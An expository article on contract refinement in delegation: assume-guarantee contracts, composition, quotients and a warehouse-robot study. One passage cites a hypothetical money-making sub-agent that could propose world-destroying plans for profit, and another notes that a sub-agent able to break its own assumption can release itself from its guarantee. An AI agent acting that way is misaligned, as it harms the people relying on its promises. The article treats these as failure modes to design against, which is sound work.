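# Contract Refinement and Safe Delegation: When a Sub-Agent's Guarantees Preserve a Parent's Objective

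## Delegation, specifications and contracts

Contract refinement is a way to prove that a whole task will still meet its specification after part of it is delegated. The method comes from computer science, where engineers use it to build cars, aircraft and software from parts made by separate teams. The *parent* delegates the work and holds the specification for the whole task. A *sub-agent* carries out a part of it. Either may be a person, a program or an AI agent, and the basic definitions are the same in each case.

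Delegation can fail even when every worker follows instructions. Suppose an organiser is planning a cold supper in a rented hall on a hot day. The organiser asks a caterer to put the food in the hall's refrigerator by noon, and a cleaner to leave the kitchen spotless, with every appliance off, by one o'clock. The caterer puts the food in the refrigerator on time. The cleaner scrubs the kitchen and turns off every appliance, including the refrigerator. When the guests arrive at six, the food is warm and can't be served. The caterer was relying on the refrigerator to stay cold, but nobody had agreed to keep it on.

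Engineers know this kind of failure well. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) quotes earlier writers on system engineering who say that almost all integration failures occur at the interfaces between parts, mostly because specifications are incomplete, inconsistent or misunderstood. These failures are also expensive because they show up late. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) reprint a 2008 market survey that they still consider telling, in which 63% of integration and testing tasks in the car industry ran late.

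The parent needs to know which promises by the sub-agent are enough to prove that the parent's specification holds. Incer and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a company that splits a system's specification in two, builds one half itself and gives the other half to a supplier. If the split is sound and each half meets its own specification, the company knows that the assembled system will meet the original one, without having to know how the supplier did the work.

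### The vocabulary

A *behaviour* is one complete history of everything that matters to the task, including the things no worker controls. In one behaviour of the supper, the food goes into the refrigerator at 11:40, the refrigerator goes off at 12:50, the temperature is 31 degrees by three, and the guests arrive at six. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, also record in each behaviour who caused each change. They compare a clock circuit, which waits for an acknowledgement before it ticks again, with an "anti-clock", which sends acknowledgements and waits for ticks. The two circuits display the same sequence of values, so only the record of who changed what distinguishes them. It likewise matters whether the cleaner or a power cut turned off the refrigerator.

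A *property* is the set of behaviours that pass some test. "The refrigerator is never off for more than an hour while there is food in it" is a property, since any given day either passes or fails. A *specification* is a property that somebody requires. The organiser's specification is that sixty people get a supper fit to eat, for no more than 900 euros. A system satisfies a property only if every behaviour it can display passes the test. An arrangement that would have worked on most days, but not on a hot one, therefore does not meet the specification.

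The *environment* of a worker is everything the worker does not control. For the caterer, it includes the weather, the power supply and the cleaner. Each sub-agent is part of every other sub-agent's environment, which causes much of the subject's difficulty. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) points out that a sufficiently hostile environment will defeat any system. Anyone who wants to promise something useful therefore has to describe the environment first.

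That description is the *assumption*, a property that the worker counts on the environment to have. The *guarantee* is what the worker owes when the assumption holds. A *contract* is the pair. In the caterer's contract, the assumption is that the refrigerator stays on until six, and the guarantee is that the food will be fit to eat at six.

Assumptions are easily mistaken for requirements. In Abadi and Lamport's keyboard example, a designer may assume that the user never presses two keys at once, and the system must then behave correctly only for users who press one key at a time. But nobody can implement a specification that *requires* users not to press two keys at once without controlling what they press. Similarly, the caterer's assumption about the refrigerator does not keep it on.

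Ordinary commercial contracts have the same structure. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, gives the example of a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of no more than 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it across the city within four hours. If the parcel weighs 6 kilograms, the courier owes nothing. Meyer draws a rule for software from this, that the client is at fault if it fails to meet its conditions, and the supplier is at fault if the client meets them but the result does not follow.

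Neither worker at the supper is at fault by that rule. The caterer's assumption failed, so the caterer owed nothing, and the cleaner delivered a clean kitchen with everything off. The parent made the mistake of handing out two contracts without checking that anyone had guaranteed what the caterer assumed. Adding the clause "leave the refrigerator on" to the cleaner's contract would have supplied that guarantee. A human cleaner might have opened the door, seen the prawns and reconsidered, and most everyday delegation relies on such good sense. Meyer allows a contract to include general rules, such as the relevant laws, without writing them out each time. But a proof can use a background rule only if the parties are bound by it, and when the sub-agent is a program, somebody has to supply the rule.

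### Safety and liveness

Some violations of a guarantee can be detected immediately, while others can never be detected conclusively. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized this distinction, which Leslie Lamport had drawn in 1977.

A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happen. The organiser's spending limit is a safety property because if the bill goes over 900 euros, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can change the fact that it did. A *liveness property* requires that some good thing happen eventually, and no finite history can violate it. "Every guest is eventually served" is a liveness property because however long the guests have been waiting, the food may still come. In Alpern and Schneider's examples from computing, the requirement that two processes never execute protected sections of code at the same time is a safety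 property, and the requirement that a program eventually stop is a liveness property.

They proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. For example, in "the waiters serve only drinks until the food comes, and the food does come", the ban on serving anything else before the food is the safety part, and the arrival of the food is the liveness part. A safety proof shows that each step of the work preserves some condition, while a liveness proof shows that the work keeps reducing some quantity that cannot decrease forever.

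Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Supper by seven" is a safety property because anyone can see at one minute past seven that it has failed. A parent who wants to catch breaches as they happen therefore has good reason to put a deadline on every promise. But safety properties alone are not enough. Abadi and Lamport observe that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property. For example, a caterer who never turns up still meets the requirements not to overspend and not to poison anyone.

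### Limits, goals and things to maximise

The parent's *objective* is what the parent wants to achieve, and some objectives survive delegation much better than others.

A *constraint* is a condition that every behaviour must meet, like the limit of 900 euros. Delegation preserves constraints well. If every behaviour that the contracts allow stays under the limit, the organiser does not need to know which one the caterer will choose, because even a spiteful caterer cannot exceed the limit without breaking the contract.

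A goal that must stay reachable is harder to preserve than a constraint. Ruling out behaviours can never break a constraint, because the remaining behaviours still meet it, but it can remove the only behaviours that reached the goal. Suppose the organiser wants it to remain possible, all afternoon, to feed sixty people at six, and the contract lets the caterer cancel with a full refund until five. A caterer who cancels at 4:55 breaks no rule about money or hygiene but leaves no way to serve supper.

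The parent also has an objective it wants maximised, such as the best supper that 900 euros can buy. A caterer who brings sixty plates of cold boiled potatoes for 899 euros has kept a contract about quantity, price and hygiene. The contract allowed suppers of very different quality and did not oblige the caterer to pick a good one. The organiser can add thresholds (at least four dishes, at least one of them hot), and each threshold is another constraint, with all the advantages of one. "As good as possible" is a different kind of requirement because it compares the supper that took place with suppers that did not, so nobody can check it by inspecting a single evening.

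Abadi and Lamport's framework has the same limitation with averages. It can express the requirement that a system's average response time stay below a millisecond within any single run of at least 10,000 requests, but not a requirement on the average over all possible runs, because that average is not a property of any single run. So a proof that delegation preserves a constraint does not automatically extend to a quantity that the parent wants to maximise. The parent needs further premises about how the sub-agent chooses among the behaviours its contract allows and, if the quantity is an average, about how likely each environment is.

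Greater effort by the sub-agent does not close this gap and can widen it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes an agent that wants to save the world and, to fund this, creates a sub-agent whose only aim is to make money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that seem merely profitable but would destroy the world for more profit. In a milder example from the survey, someone who drafts basketball players on height alone ends up with a team that plays worse than its height suggested, because height is only loosely correlated with ability.

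### Where contracts came from

The practice of pairing a precondition with a promised result began with proofs about single programs. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), building on work by Robert Floyd, attached to each program a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and a result (now usually called a "postcondition"), which will then be true when it finishes. If one program's result is the next one's precondition, their proofs combine into a proof about running the two in sequence. Hoare's rules don't guarantee that a program finishes, so they cover safety but not liveness. Hoare also noted that a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that meets the same criterion. Ralph-Johan Back, in a 1978 doctoral thesis, and later Carroll Morgan developed a calculus for doing this systematically. The programmer starts with a specification,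 which may be too abstract to run, and rewrites it step by step into a working program. Each step preserves every guarantee of the previous version. This is called *refinement*. A contract that refines another must also accept every environment that the original accepted.

Programs that run concurrently and share data disrupt this scheme, because one may change a value while another is using it. C. B. Jones addressed this problem in an Oxford thesis, *Development Methods for Computer Programs Including a Notion of Interference* (1981), and then in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983). Jones added a rely-condition, which describes the changes a program can expect others to make, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes it may make itself. Earlier methods proved each finished part correct on its own and then checked that the proofs did not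 interfere, so a wrong assumption could surface only after people had built on it. Jones wanted proof that the conditions were compatible before anyone developed the parts separately. A delegating parent needs the same order of work, because once the sub-agents have started, it is late to discover that their contracts conflict.

Meyer brought preconditions and postconditions into everyday programming through the language Eiffel, where they are part of the program text. Abadi and Lamport developed a language-independent theory of when the guarantees of several parts, each relying on the others, add up to a guarantee by the whole. In a later note on *Composing Specifications*, Lamport recalled that they several times convinced themselves of incorrect results, and found the errors only by trying to write structured proofs. They also came to think that their original form of contract was too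 lax, because a system could break its guarantee first and still satisfy the contract if the environment broke its assumption afterwards. Their *Conjoining Specifications* requires the guarantee to hold at least one step longer than the assumption.

The theory that treats contracts as mathematical objects came out of industrial supply chains. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) traces the need for it to the 1980s, when aircraft and car makers began buying whole subsystems from suppliers and found errors only during assembly. Its contracts pair assumptions with promises so that each firm knows what it is responsible for. Engineers can compare and combine these contracts, and in later versions of the theory they can compute what a missing part would have to promise.

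Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason, came to a related question separately. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "robust delegation" for the problem of how an agent could build a successor more intelligent than itself and still rely on it to pursue the original agent's goals. An engineer can usually write down what would count as a breach by a supplier. Demski and Garrabrant think that, besides the risk that a successor might be malicious, nobody can yet say exactly what it would mean for it not to be.

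## When one contract refines another

When a parent delegates work, a sub-agent often offers a different contract from the one the parent requested. For example, the parent may want a job done for 40 euros, and a sub-agent may offer to do it for 35 with its own conditions. The parent can safely accept if the offered contract *refines* the requested one.

Suppose a parent agent is buying equipment from suppliers whose final prices may be higher than their quotes. The parent's contract assumes that final prices are at most 10% above the quotes, and guarantees that total spending is at most 100 euros. Two sub-agents do all the buying. Sub-agent 1 guarantees to spend at most 60 euros, provided nobody else orders from supplier X, which has only enough cheap stock for one order. The parent wants sub-agent 2 to spend at most 40 euros on the remaining items if final prices are at most 10% above the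 quotes.

### Contracts as pairs of sets

Let B be the set of all conceivable behaviours. How much detail a behaviour needs depends on the question. Incer Romeo (2022), in *The Algebra of Contracts*, gives the example of a voltage amplifier. A behaviour is a pair of numbers, the input and the output, if only the amplifier's static operation matters, and a function of time if its changes over time matter too. For the purchasing job, a behaviour needs only four entries: the price overrun, what each of the two sub-agents spends, and whether sub-agent 2 orders from supplier X.

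A property is a subset of B. The theory treats a worker as the set of behaviours it can display, which is also a subset of B. Sub-agent 2 doesn't control prices, so its set includes behaviours with every possible overrun. When workers M and N operate together, only behaviours in both sets can occur, so their joint set is the intersection M ∩ N.

A contract C = (A, G) consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, both subsets of B. The contract accepts an environment E if E ⊆ A, that is, if every behaviour in E is also in A. A worker M implements the contract if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E that the contract accepts. The largest such environment is A itself, so it is enough to check that M ∩ A ⊆ G. This is the same as

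M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. In words, whatever M does, either the guarantee holds or the assumption has failed.

The *saturated contract* of (A, G) is (A, G ∪ ¬A), which adds this alternative to the guarantee. Sub-agent 2's guarantee becomes "spend at most 40 euros, or prices ran more than 10% over". Saturation changes neither the environments nor the implementations. Guarantees that differ only outside A have the same implementations, and Incer and colleagues remove this ambiguity by using the largest one as the standard form. From here on, every contract is saturated, so M implements C exactly when M ⊆ G.

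Engineers already write requirements with this meaning. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) have a language model design a warehouse robot's controller using requirements written in SysML v2, a standard language for modelling systems. A SysML v2 requirement lists assumed constraints and required constraints, and it means that if all the assumed constraints are true, all the required ones must be true.

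Some conditions, however, belong in the guarantee rather than the assumption. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes an agent that issues refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and guarantees to keep refunds within the authorized limit. A customer's refund request is a trigger inside the guarantee and creates an obligation during the run. If the policy service fails, the agent is excused, but if no customer requests a refund, the agent has nothing to do yet.

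### The definition and its proof

A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G), written C′ ≼ C, when

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

The refining contract accepts every environment the original accepts and allows only behaviours the original allows. These two inclusions run in opposite directions, and people often get the first one wrong. A sub-agent that adds conditions to its offer shrinks A′, the set of environments it accepts, even though the conditions may seem to make the offer more precise.

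Under this definition, any component that implements C′ meets C's original guarantee in every environment that C accepts. Suppose M implements C′ and E is an environment that C accepts. Then E ⊆ A ⊆ A′, so C′ also accepts E, and M ⊆ G′ ⊆ G, so M also implements C. Every behaviour of M and E together therefore lies in both A and G. Inside A, the saturated guarantee allows only what the original guarantee allowed, so the original guarantee holds. The proof assumes only that M implements C′.

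Suppose the parent receives two offers for sub-agent 2's part of the job. One is to spend at most 35 euros even if prices run 20% over. The other is to spend at most 30 euros if prices run at most 5% over. The table gives the most that sub-agent 2 could spend without breaking each contract.

| Price overrun | Parent's request | "35, up to 20% over" | "30, up to 5% over" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 35 | 30 |
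| 8% | 40 | 35 | no limit |
| 15% | no limit | 35 | no limit |
| 25% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The offer of 35 refines the request because in every row it allows no more than the request does. The offer of 30 does not, although its price is lower. At an overrun of 8%, a sub-agent could spend 70 euros and still comply with that contract. If sub-agent 1 spent its full 60, the total would be 130, when the parent had promised 100 under those conditions.

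The comparison has to use saturated guarantees. Suppose a third sub-agent accepts overruns of up to 20% and promises to spend at most 40 euros if the overrun is 10% or less, and at most 45 if it is higher. This offer also refines the request, because it allows spending above the parent's limit of 40 only when the overrun exceeds 10%, where the request sets no limit. Comparing the unsaturated guarantees would wrongly rule the offer out, because 45 is more than 40.

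A program can check refinement whenever it can check whether one set contains another. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for contracts written as lists of linear inequalities, like the ones in the purchasing job. For these contracts, refinement can be checked with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Here it would look for the most that sub-agent 2 could spend with overruns of up to 10%. Under the first offer the maximum is 35, which is within the limit, and under the second there is no maximum.

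Refinement is also transitive. If C″ ≼ C′ and C′ ≼ C, then A ⊆ A′ ⊆ A″ and G″ ⊆ G′ ⊆ G, so C″ ≼ C. Suppose sub-agent 2 takes the job at 35 euros and passes all of it to a buying service, which promises at most 33 euros for overruns of up to 25%. The service's contract refines sub-agent 2's, so it also refines the parent's request, even if the parent doesn't know about the service. Each party checks only the contract directly below its own. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the chain gets longer, but if one link fails the check, the proof no longer holds for anything below it.

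Damera and colleagues point out that SysML v2 lets an engineer "specialize" a requirement by adding assumed constraints. The specialized version then accepts fewer environments, so it does not necessarily refine the original. The language also has a "Refinement" label, but it records only that one element depends on another, not that one contract refines another.

### Putting the parts together

The parent has two sub-agents and one promise to keep. It therefore needs the contract that their combined work satisfies, which is the *composition* of their contracts:

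C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The guarantee requires every behaviour of the pair to satisfy both contracts. The assumption is more complicated because each sub-agent is part of the other's environment. Incer and colleagues derive it from a principle they credit to Abadi and Lamport: any implementation of C₁, operating in an environment that the composition accepts, must provide an acceptable environment for C₂, and vice versa.

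The formula follows in a few steps. The largest implementation of C₁ is G₁, so an environment E is safe for C₂ if E ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂, which means E ⊆ A₂ ∪ ¬G₁. Likewise, E is safe for C₁ if E ⊆ A₁ ∪ ¬G₂. The weakest assumption that secures both is

(A₂ ∪ ¬G₁) ∩ (A₁ ∪ ¬G₂).

In a saturated contract, every behaviour outside the guarantee lies inside the assumption, so multiplying out the expression gives (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂). The second part contains the behaviours in which at least one sub-agent has broken its contract. These can't occur while both sub-agents keep their contracts, so accepting them does no harm. One sub-agent's guarantee can therefore supply what the other assumes, and the outside world doesn't have to.

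The purchasing job shows why the parent should do this calculation before signing any contracts. Sub-agent 1's limit of 60 euros and sub-agent 2's limit of 40 add up to 100, but the two can spend more than that without breaking their contracts. Suppose prices match the quotes and sub-agent 2 spends 40 euros on an order from supplier X. Sub-agent 1's assumption then fails, so it may spend 75 euros, bringing the total to 115. The composition therefore does not refine the parent's contract.

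It does if sub-agent 2 also guarantees not to order from supplier X. If the overrun is at most 10% and both sub-agents keep their contracts, sub-agent 2 spends at most 40 euros and avoids X. Sub-agent 1's assumption therefore holds, so it spends at most 60 euros. The total is at most 100 euros, and both sub-agents' assumptions hold. The extra clause was easy to find here, but in general an operation called the quotient computes what a missing part must guarantee.

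Once C₁ ⊗ C₂ refines the parent's contract, each sub-agent can refine its own contract independently. Suppose C₁′ ≼ C₁ and C₂′ ≼ C₂. Then the new joint guarantee is at least as strong as the old one, because G₁′ ∩ G₂′ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂. The new joint assumption is at least as wide, because A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊆ A₁′ ∩ A₂′ and every behaviour outside the old joint guarantee is also outside the new one. So C₁′ ⊗ C₂′ ≼ C₁ ⊗ C₂, and by transitivity C₁′ ⊗ C₂′ refines the parent's contract.

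The parent therefore checks the split once. Sub-agent 1 can later tighten its limit to 55 euros, and sub-agent 2 can switch to the offer of 35 (still without ordering from X), and neither has to tell the other. The same holds for any number of sub-agents. Incer Romeo notes that composition is commutative and associative, so the parent can combine the contracts in any order.

In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used the proof assistant Coq to check much of this theory. They proved that saturation preserves a contract's meaning, that refinement is transitive, and that the composition formula gives the strongest contract satisfying the Abadi–Lamport principle. They also warn that composing contradictory contracts can produce one that no worker can implement, and that composition doesn't detect this. A parent could therefore have a valid refinement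 proof for a contract that can't be fulfilled.

Independence also has a drawback, because fixed shares rule out combinations that would have suited the parent. If sub-agent 1 spends 62 euros and sub-agent 2 spends 38, the total is still 100, but sub-agent 1 has broken its contract. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026) discuss the same trade-off for networks of controllers in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*. Dividing a network into smaller groups makes each group's plan easier to compute, but each group has to allow for more uncertainty about its neighbours, so its plan becomes more cautious.

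The refinement check itself is no stricter than necessary in their setting, where the network's contract makes no assumptions and each agent's task concerns only its own behaviour. They prove that the composition refines the network's contract if and only if the network is certain to meet its specification whenever every group keeps its contract. So if the check fails in this setting, the groups can all keep their contracts while the network misses its specification.

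### Two relatives of the definition

The *refinement calculus*, Back and Morgan's method for turning a specification into a program step by step, compares programs by their *weakest preconditions*. The weakest precondition wp(c, ψ) describes all the starting states from which program c is certain to finish with the desired result ψ true. In *Refinement*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock define a program c₂ as a refinement of c₁ if wp(c₁, ψ) implies wp(c₂, ψ) for every result ψ, so c₂ guarantees each result from every starting state from which c₁ does.

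Suppose c₁ sets x to either 1 or 2, chosen arbitrarily, and c₂ always sets x to 1. Then c₂ refines c₁, because it guarantees everything c₁ does, such as that x is at most 2, and also guarantees that x is 1. As in contract refinement, the better program works in at least as many situations and allows fewer outcomes. But because a weakest precondition requires the program to finish, this comparison already covers one liveness property, termination. It also covers every result anyone might want, including results nobody wrote down.

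*Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) brings the method closer to delegation by treating programs and specifications as contracts that regulate independent agents, each able to change the world and choose between courses of action. Refinement is then a relation between contracts, and a program is correct if it refines its specification.

In Morgan's version, a specification has a precondition, a postcondition and a "frame", which lists the variables that the program may change. A frame would have helped the organiser of the cold supper. If the cleaner's frame had covered the floors and worktops but not the refrigerator's power, the cleaner would not have been allowed to switch the refrigerator off. The instruction to turn off every appliance would have conflicted with that frame, and the organiser could have noticed the conflict on paper.

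*Behavioural subtyping* defines when a program can use one kind of object in place of another. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, require that any property provable about objects of the general type also hold for objects of the subtype. Matching the names and types of operations is not enough. A stack returns the newest item first and a queue returns the oldest first, so a program that expects a stack will probably fail with a queue, even if both have operations called "put" and "get".

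Their rules for each operation follow the same pattern as contract refinement. The subtype's operation must work in every state where the general type's operation does, and its result must satisfy at least the same conditions. A stack can therefore stand in for a "bag", a collection that may return its items in any order. A 32-bit integer can't stand in for a 64-bit one, because some calculations that succeed with the larger type fail with the smaller. Like the 30-euro offer, the smaller type accepts too few situations.

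Liskov and Wing also address a problem that matters when a sub-agent has more abilities than its job requires. Two users might share a stack that one of them knows only as a bag. The other can replace the top item, an operation that bags don't have. Checking only the shared operations would miss this one. Liskov and Wing therefore add "constraints" on an object's whole history, which the extra operations must also respect. For example, a bag's maximum size never changes, so no operation on the stack may change it. Their rules cover safety properties but not liveness.

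### When the assumption fails

Refinement protects the parent only in environments that meet the assumptions of its own contract. The parent's contract and the original request to the sub-agent, with its limit of 40 euros, both assume that prices run at most 10% over. If prices run 12% over, a sub-agent that accepted that request could spend 4,000 euros, and neither agent would have broken its contract.

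The 35-euro offer would still hold at 12%, but at 21% its limit would no longer apply either. A parent can ask for a fallback by combining two contracts for the same sub-agent, such as "at most 40 if prices run at most 10% over" and "at most 50 if they run at most 30% over". Their *conjunction* accepts the environments of either contract and requires both saturated guarantees, (A ∪ A′, G ∩ G′). At an overrun of 20%, the sub-agent must still stay within the limit of 50, but above 30% neither limit applies.

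Sub-agent 1's assumption can fail even when prices match the quotes, because it depends on where sub-agent 2 shops. The saturated guarantee includes every behaviour in which the assumption fails, whoever caused the failure. So a sub-agent that can make its own assumption fail can release itself from its guarantee, unless another contract forbids it from doing so.

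## Working out what a sub-agent must promise

In the purchasing job, the parent could find the missing clause, "order nothing from supplier X", by inspection. A parent with twenty sub-agents will probably overlook a clause, so it needs a way to calculate the missing clauses from the contracts it already has.

In what engineers call the *missing-component problem*, the parent has a contract for the whole task and has settled the contracts of every part but one. It wants the remaining sub-agent to make the weakest promise that still ensures the whole meets that contract. A stronger promise would also work, but every unnecessary condition rules out sub-agents, or ways of working, that would have done the job.

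Damera and colleagues trace the problem to a 1983 paper by Philip Merlin and Gregor Bochmann on communication protocols. Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues gave a general solution for assume-guarantee contracts in *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2018). They observed that industry had generally relied on rules of thumb, and that a comprehensive review of contract theory had reported no known general solution for such contracts.

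### The quotient

Let C = (A, G) be the parent's contract and C₁ = (A₁, G₁) the contract of the part that is already fixed, both saturated. If several parts are fixed, C₁ is the composition of their contracts. The *quotient* is

C/C₁ = (A ∩ G₁, (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)).

The missing part may rely on everything the parent's contract assumes, and on the fixed part keeping its own contract. In return, it must guarantee G, which the parent's contract requires, and A₁, which the fixed part assumes; the rest of the formula is saturation.

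The name comes from arithmetic. If three identical crates may weigh at most 12 kilograms together, each may weigh at most 12/3 = 4. Íncer Romeo, Villa and colleagues (2020), in *The Quotient in Preorder Theories*, point out that many fields look for the largest solution of an expression of the form Ax ≤ B. For contracts, composition takes the place of multiplication, refinement takes the place of "≤", and the largest contract is the most permissive one. The exact statement is the quotient's *universal property*. For every saturated contract C′,

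C₁ ⊗ C′ ≼ C if and only if C′ ≼ C/C₁.

A contract for the missing part is therefore sufficient exactly when it refines the quotient.

One direction has a short proof. Suppose C′ = (A′, G′) refines the quotient, and let b be any behaviour in both G₁ and G′. If b is outside A, it is in G, because G is saturated. If b is in A, then it is in A ∩ G₁, where the quotient's guarantee allows only behaviours in G ∩ A₁. Either way b is in G, so the composition guarantees what the parent promised.

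The composition must also accept every behaviour in A. It automatically accepts anything outside G₁ ∩ G′. A behaviour in A that is inside G₁ ∩ G′ is in A ∩ G₁, so it is in A′, because C′ refines the quotient. It is also in A₁, by the previous paragraph. The composition accepts it because it is in both A₁ and A′, which completes the proof. Íncer Romeo and colleagues also prove the converse, that every sufficient contract refines the quotient, so the quotient is the weakest sufficient promise.

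For the purchasing job, the four sets are:

- A: prices run at most 10% over the quotes.
- G: the two sub-agents spend at most 100 euros in total, or prices run more than 10% over.
- A₁: sub-agent 2 orders nothing from supplier X.
- G₁: sub-agent 1 spends at most 60 euros, or sub-agent 2 orders from supplier X.

The quotient is then a contract for sub-agent 2. It assumes that prices run at most 10% over and that sub-agent 1 keeps its contract. It guarantees that total spending is at most 100 euros and that sub-agent 2 orders nothing from supplier X.

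The parent's goal concerns only money, not supplier X. The second clause comes from A₁, sub-agent 1's assumption. Damera and colleagues call this kind of clause a *preservation obligation*, because it obliges one part not to break what another part assumes. In the cold supper example, the same calculation would have added "leave the refrigerator on until six" to the cleaner's contract.

The quotient forbids sub-agent 2 from ordering from supplier X, even on a day when the sub-agents would have spent only 80 euros in total. Once sub-agent 2 places that order, sub-agent 1 may spend any amount without breaking its contract, so the contracts no longer guarantee a low total.

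The quotient also relies completely on the fixed part keeping its contract. If sub-agent 1 breaks its contract and spends 90 euros, sub-agent 2 has no obligations. Íncer Romeo and colleagues define a stricter "lower quotient" whose guarantees still apply when the fixed part fails, which suits a backup component. In the purchasing job, it would make sub-agent 2 responsible for keeping sub-agent 1's spending within 60 euros, which sub-agent 2 cannot do.

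### Promises a sub-agent can act on

Sub-agent 2 can't see what sub-agent 1 spends, so the instruction "keep the total within 100 euros" is of little use to it. By the universal property, the parent may replace the quotient with any contract that refines it. Sub-agent 1's limit is 60 euros as long as sub-agent 2 avoids supplier X, so the parent can instead ask sub-agent 2 to promise that, if prices run at most 10% over, it will spend at most 40 euros and order nothing from supplier X.

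This contract refines the quotient. It assumes less, since it no longer mentions sub-agent 1, and its guarantee is strong enough. If sub-agent 1 spends at most 60 euros, the total is at most 100. If sub-agent 1 spends more without an order from X, it has broken its contract, and the quotient requires nothing.

The replacement is stricter than the quotient. If sub-agent 1 spent only 45 euros, the quotient would let sub-agent 2 spend 55, but the replacement would still limit it to 40.

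A quotient can be computed mechanically, but finding a usable replacement for it can take engineering knowledge that the formula doesn't contain. Íncer Romeo and colleagues give the example of a car that must keep within a certain range of distances from the car in front. Its existing controller holds the distance the driver chose, within a tolerance that depends on the accuracy of the car's data about the state of both vehicles. The quotient is a condition on the distance between the cars, which no new part could control directly. The researchers rewrote it as a limit on the tolerance, then saw that a wireless link could meet that limit by passing on the front car's measurements quickly enough.

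### Why stating the goal is not enough

Many task descriptions state the goal and leave out what the neighbouring parts need. Damera and colleagues call this a *mission-only requirement*. It assumes that the neighbours work ideally and guarantees only the parent's goal. For sub-agent 2, it might be "If prices run at most 10% over and sub-agent 1 spends at most 60 euros, keep the total within 100."

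The arithmetic is right, but the requirement is unsound because it still allows the earlier failure in which the total reached 115 euros. Sub-agent 1's limit of 60 euros no longer applies if there is an order from supplier X, and once sub-agent 1 spends more than that, the mission-only requirement does not constrain sub-agent 2.

Damera and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Suppose some behaviour satisfies the parent's assumption but misses the goal, the neighbours work less than ideally, and any neighbour that misses its guarantee does so only after its own assumption has been broken. The mission-only requirement does not limit what the sub-agent does when its neighbours work less than ideally. A sub-agent can therefore meet the requirement, and its neighbours can keep their contracts, while their combined behaviour still includes that failure.

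The theorem also covers a simpler fault, in which every neighbour meets its guarantee. If a sensor's contract allows an error of 30 centimetres, an error of 29 is within the contract, but a sub-agent built for a perfect sensor may still fail. An engineer can prevent this by allowing for every tolerance, but that would not stop sub-agent 2 from ordering from supplier X.

Testing the sub-agent separately often misses both faults, because engineers usually run such *unit tests* with simple stand-ins for the neighbours. A stand-in for sub-agent 1 that always spends 60 euros doesn't need supplier X's stock, so sub-agent 2 can order from X in every test and the total never exceeds 100 euros.

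More tests of the same kind won't necessarily help. Damera and colleagues prove that a faulty sub-agent can behave exactly like a sound one whenever its neighbours are ideal. Tests that use only ideal stand-ins cannot tell the two apart, whatever they measure and however often they run. Testers can do better by checking the preservation obligations directly, which would catch any order from X that sub-agent 2 places during a test. They can also make the stand-ins perform as badly as their contracts allow.

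### The warehouse robot

Damera and colleagues tested this on a simulated warehouse robot. The robot must drive a 12-metre route and stop at a dock within 90 seconds, without exceeding 0.5 metres per second. It must also stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker who walks across the route. Three parts of its software are fixed: perception reports where people are, localization estimates the robot's position, and the drive carries out commands. The delegated part is the controller, which decides how fast to move and turn.

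Each fixed part assumes a limit on how fast the robot turns. Perception requires at most 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) per second while a person is in view, because otherwise the camera image and the laser scan don't line up. Localization allows at most 1.0 radian per second during the two seconds before a stop, and the drive allows at most 1.0 radian per second at any time. These three limits are the controller's preservation obligations.

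The controller also can't observe its true distance from the worker. The reports it receives may be up to 0.40 seconds old and may overstate the distance by up to 0.30 metres. The researchers therefore tightened the quotient into a requirement on the *reported* distance, which must be at least the required 0.40 metres plus a margin. The margin is the sum of the perception error, two small tolerances, how far the robot could have moved since the observation, and how far the worker could have approached at 1.5 metres per second. At full speed, with the oldest report allowed, the reported distance must be about 1.6 metres. They proved that this margin keeps the true distance at 0.40 metres or more. They then used a program to check on sampled cases that the tightened requirement refined the quotient, and the check failed when they left out any term of the margin.

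They gave a language model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8, one of three task descriptions:

- the requirement derived from the quotient and tightened in this way
- a mission-only requirement, which treated every report as exact and current
- a task in ordinary language, which stated the goal, the limits of each fixed part and the turning speeds those parts assumed

The model first tried to write a whole controller, and then a "governor" that adjusts the commands of an existing one. It had up to six attempts at each, and none passed the unit tests under any of the three descriptions. It then chose a governor from a menu of 384.

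The researchers ran every design on the menu through the unit tests, which covered 482 scenarios, so the main comparison doesn't depend on the model's skill. Under the derived requirement, with stand-ins at the limits of their contracts, 12 designs passed, and all 12 kept the robot within its overall requirement at those limits. Under the mission-only requirement, with ideal stand-ins, 112 designs passed, but 88 of them broke the overall requirement once the neighbours were at their limits.

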